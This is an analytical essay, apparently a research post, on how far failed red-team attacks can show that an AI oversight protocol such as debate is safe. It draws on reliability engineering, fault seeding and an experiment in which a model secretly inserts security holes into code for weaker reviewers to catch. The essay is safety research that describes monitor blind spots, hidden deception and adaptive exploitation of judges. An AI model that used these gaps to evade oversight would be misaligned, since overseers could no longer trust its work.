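Engineers who test safety-critical software have the same problem. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead, in the worst case, to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that a run with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a run with a few. If outcomes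 come in long streaks, testers may see a perfect record only because they have seen a single streak, and a few scattered failures are evidence against such streaks.

### When the attacker changes after the test

The zero-failure bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software tests can support predictions only if they are statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in use. They added that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

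The attempts an oversight protocol faces during training change by design, because they come from a model that adapts to the judge's rewards. A 1% success rate among human attackers is therefore not an estimate of the success rate halfway through training.

Later researchers have tried to calculate how much old evidence is worth after such a change. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines an assessor's beliefs with test results. The assessor states only those beliefs that the evidence supports, then works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with them (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

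*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and will now drive in summer. The assessor in this example is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, but 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are still worth only about 120 summer ones. The winter scenarios raise the assessor's confidence in the car from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More winter driving would soon stop helping, because the remaining doubt about whether summer is more dangerous limits how confident the assessor can be.

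A developer who moves from human attackers to a trained AI is in a worse position, because the protocol will probably face harder conditions. Few people would be 90% confident that the AI's attacks will be no more dangerous than the red team's. Without some belief of that kind, the calculation gives no reason to apply the red team's results to the AI.

### What an average hides

Suppose the honest side wins 45 of 50 debates in a hypothetical experiment. Its 90% win rate equals the threshold that Barnes and colleagues wanted to beat, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the estimate is fairly imprecise.

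Suppose the dishonest debaters tried ten strategies five times each, and nine lost every debate while one won all five. If every strategy really had a 10% chance of winning each debate, at least one would win all five in only about one such experiment in 10,000. The protocol almost certainly has a flaw. The honest debaters' average win rate of 90% doesn't describe how they did against any of the ten strategies, and training will favour the strategy that beats them.

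It takes only a few debates to test a particular dishonest strategy. For training, the strategy only has to lose more often than it wins. A strategy that wins half its debates on average would lose five in a row about 3% of the time, and ten in a row about 0.1% of the time, so ten debates are usually enough to test any one known strategy. If red-teamers have tried ten strategies, more debates with those ten would give a more precise average win rate but no information about an eleventh.

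### How likely it is that a flaw remains

We can use Bayes' rule to account for attack strategies that nobody tried. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that the protocol has an exploitable flaw, and that the red team finds 90% of the flaws that humans are able to find. Let $s$ be the probability that an exploitable flaw is one that humans are able to find.

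Take 200 protocols, of which 100 have a flaw, and let $s$ be one half. Fifty of the flaws are then within reach, and the red team finds 45. The remaining 55 flawed protocols pass the test along with the 100 sound ones, so a protocol that passes has a 55 in 155 chance of being flawed, or 35%. In general,

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{1-0.9s}{2-0.9s}.$$

| Flaws within human reach | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, if the team finds 90% of them | The same, if the team finds 99% |
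|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 1% |
| Half | 35% | 34% |
| A tenth | 48% | 47% |

Replacing a good red team with an excellent one helps a lot if people could in principle find every flaw, but hardly at all otherwise. People who think human adversaries are a fair test are in effect assuming a number near the top of the table, and sceptics are assuming one near the bottom. Red-teaming can't settle which is right, because the attacks fail whether the protocol has no flaw or has one that people can't find.

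The conclusion also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the test. If half the possible flaws are within the red team's reach, a clean result lowers an initial estimate of 10% to 6%, and one of 90% to 83%.

A defender of human testing can object that a bad protocol rarely has just one flaw. If it has five unrelated flaws, each with an even chance of being within the red team's reach, the team would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. If the protocol was as likely to be flawed as not before the test, a clean result would leave about a 5% chance that it is flawed. This objection is a good one for the first test of a new protocol.

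A run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety after repairs. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar pattern in debugging, where programmers find and remove the most frequent faults early and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A developer who repairs every flaw the red team finds is left mostly with flaws that people can't find. Suppose people can find half of 100 flaws and the developer removes 90% of those. People can then find only five of the remaining 55, so the share they can find has fallen from 50% to 9%. A clean result from the next red team therefore belongs near the bottom row of the table.

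### Planting flaws to measure a red team

A developer can at least estimate the 90% in this calculation by planting flaws in the protocol without telling the red team and counting how many it finds. Software engineers call this fault seeding. The developer could secretly instruct the judge to believe any argument that includes a percentage, or remove a rule that earlier testers had found necessary. The OpenAI debates would supply several flaws of the second kind, although red-teamers who had read about those debates would have an unfair advantage.

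Suppose the developer plants 20 flaws and the team finds 18. The team's estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the true rate were 70%, a clean result would leave a 23% chance of a flaw, compared with 9% in the table, even if every flaw were within the team's reach. Twenty planted flaws therefore give only a rough estimate. If the team also found nine genuine flaws, the usual estimate would be ten in total, with one still to be found. This assumes that genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

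Planted flaws are most useful when the team does badly, because the developer learns how weak the evidence is before relying on it. If the team finds only 4 of the 20, its failure to find a real flaw would lower the chance that there is one only from 50% to 44%.

However, somebody has to think of a flaw to plant it. Planted flaws therefore measure how well the team finds the kinds of flaws humans can think of, but not how large that set is. Asking more ingenious people to design them doesn't solve the problem, because their ideas are also limited to what humans can think of.

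It may help if the people or models that plant the flaws are more capable than those looking for them. Physicists could plant flaws that a lay red team wouldn't have invented, then vary the gap in knowledge to see how quickly the team's success falls. Overman and Bayati (2026) used a similar arrangement to test code reviewers in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Claude Opus 4.6 designed a security hole for each of 300 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had secret instructions to insert it in about half of them, and ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the code without knowing what to look for. But the holes were all of familiar types, such as a way for outsiders to run commands on a database, so a human security expert could have thought of any of them.

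### Why tests can't establish very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini wrote their paper because some computers on civil aircraft had to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that the program runs for another $t$ hours is

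$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there are even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To get even odds of another billion hours, testers would have to run it for a billion hours first, which is over 100,000 years. By the same formula, if 300 attacks on an oversight protocol have all failed, there are even odds that the next 300 will all fail too, but only a 0.03% chance that the next million will.

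Prior beliefs can improve the odds, but only if they are already very strong. In one example, an observer wants even odds that a program will last a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. This observer essentially has to start the test already believing that the program will last that long.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in a different way, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. This assumes that the chance of failure per input never changes. Butler and Finelli note that if it did, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment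 of the flight, which would take even more testing.

An oversight protocol for ordinary research help doesn't need this kind of reliability. If a wrong answer wastes a week of someone's time, a developer could reasonably accept a 1% error rate. These results are a serious obstacle only where one rewarded failure could lead to a catastrophe, and in those cases relying on a count of failed attacks seems hopeless.

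Littlewood and Strigini also considered arguments from a good track record. Suppose a developer's testing procedure has approved five earlier models and all five proved safe. For someone with no prior opinion, the expected chance that the sixth will also be safe is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 86\%.$$

They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones. That assumption looks especially weak for AI, because developers build each generation to be more capable than the last.

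### Later replies from reliability engineers

Other engineers took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody could support a claim of fewer than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed a fixed limit. How much testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They still thought some requirements could not be shown to be met before a system goes into use.

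They also wrote that, since 1993, faster computers had made it practical to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so the number of tests was no longer always the main limitation. It then mattered more whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for deciding whether each output was correct. The same would happen if a developer used AI attackers to make three million attempts against a model that imitates the judge. The zero-failure bound would look very low, but it would be only as reliable as the imitation and the answer key.

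A more constructive reply separates software that contains faults from software that has none. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of getting through $n$ uses without failure as

$$c + (1-c)(1-p)^n,$$

where $c$ is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults and $p$ is its chance of failing on each use if it does. With invented values of 95% for $c$ and 1% for $p$, the faulty part contributes almost nothing after a thousand uses, but the total never falls below 95%, however long the software runs.

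Some evidence for a high $c$ has to come from outside the tests. In aviation, engineers get this evidence by examining the requirements and the code. For debate, it could come partly from a proof, but a proof wouldn't justify 95% by itself, because the flaw could also be in the human judge.

Rushby and colleagues use the formula to explain how aviation manages with so little testing. A thousand test flights may support a claim about the first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying, but not about the hundreds of millions of flights a type of aircraft may make. If those months pass without failure, the extra experience supports a claim about the next six months and a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping.

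A developer could copy this by training in short stages and checking the model after each one. This seems better than a single test before a long run, but it differs from aviation in two important ways. A crash is obvious, whereas a successful deception looks like good work, so the developer would count it as a reason to go on to the next stage. Training also changes the model between stages.

### A guarantee against any attacker

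Overman and Bayati tested their code reviewers as part of a method whose guarantee doesn't require future attacks to resemble past ones. It applies while a model is in use, and works like this:

1. The model proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Weaker overseers rate every action. Each action gets a penalty equal to the total difference between its ratings and the fallback's.
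3. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ makes it more cautious.
4. Afterwards, somebody records the harm done as a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, and the system changes $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \eta(\ell-\alpha)$.

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the developer will accept, and $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ changes. Adding up the changes over $T$ actions, $\lambda$ rises in total by $\eta$ times the amount by which the losses exceed $\alpha T$. But it can't keep rising, because above some level $\bar\lambda$ the system always chooses the harmless fallback. The losses can therefore exceed $\alpha T$ only by a fixed amount, and if $\lambda$ starts at $\lambda_0$,

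$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the model chooses its actions, so the bound holds even if the model adapts to the overseers.

In the programming experiment, the model with no oversight solved 29.0% of the tasks, and 55.0% of its patches contained a planted security hole. When the oversight method was used with a target of 5%, exactly 5.0% of the patches contained a hole, but the model solved only 14.3% of the tasks, about half as many as without oversight. Always choosing the fallback, a patch written with much less effort, would have solved 12.0%.

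The guarantee holds only if somebody notices the harm. Overman and Bayati knew which patches were dangerous because they had arranged for the holes themselves. They show that random mistakes in recording the losses do little damage in the long run. Systematic mistakes are worse, because an error of up to $\sigma$ in the recorded loss can raise the bound by up to $\sigma$. Recording a hidden failure as a success is an error of a full point, which makes the bound useless. Scalable oversight is meant for situations where failures can be hidden in this way.

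The method also controls only a long-run average, so a target of 1% over a million actions allows about 10,000 harmful ones. That is the same number as the upper bound after 300 failed attacks and no successful ones. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It limits which actions a model takes but doesn't change what training rewards, so a protocol could use it and still teach the model to deceive.

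### What a test report should contain

If a developer reports only that 300 attacks failed, readers can conclude very little. To judge how strong that evidence is, they need at least the following information.

| What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The attackers' skill, compared with the judge and with the model due for training | It affects how many flaws are within the team's reach |
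| Hours worked, and every strategy tried with its wins and losses | Many attempts may repeat a few ideas, and an average can hide a strategy that always wins |
| Access to the rules, past verdicts and AI help, and whether the judge was a person or a model | The trained AI may have more information, or face a different judge |
| Pay, prizes and what counted as a success | Attackers may have had little reason to persist |
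| How many flaws the developer planted, who designed them and how many the team found | This estimates how well the team searches |
| The stopping rule, with all earlier tests and repairs | A clean run means less if the developer kept trying until one occurred |

Readers can easily overlook how a developer decided when to stop testing. Suppose the true success rate is 1%. A run of 300 attacks then has a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that every attack fails. A developer who makes up to 20 such runs, changing some irrelevant detail of the rules after each run that isn't clean, has about a 63% chance of getting a clean one. If the developer publishes only that run, readers will calculate the usual upper limit of 1% and have far too much confidence in it.

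Real repairs, by contrast, may lower the attacks' success rate. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failure afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in it. The developer should therefore count only the attacks made since the last change to the rules, and report the earlier ones separately.

In a good report, the developer might state that eight professional debaters spent 400 hours attacking the final rules, with full access and a large prize. It might add that they found 18 of 20 planted flaws and stopped after a preset number of attempts. Readers could use most of this in the Bayesian calculation, but they would still have to assume what share of flaws humans could find, so the developer should state the share it assumed and why.
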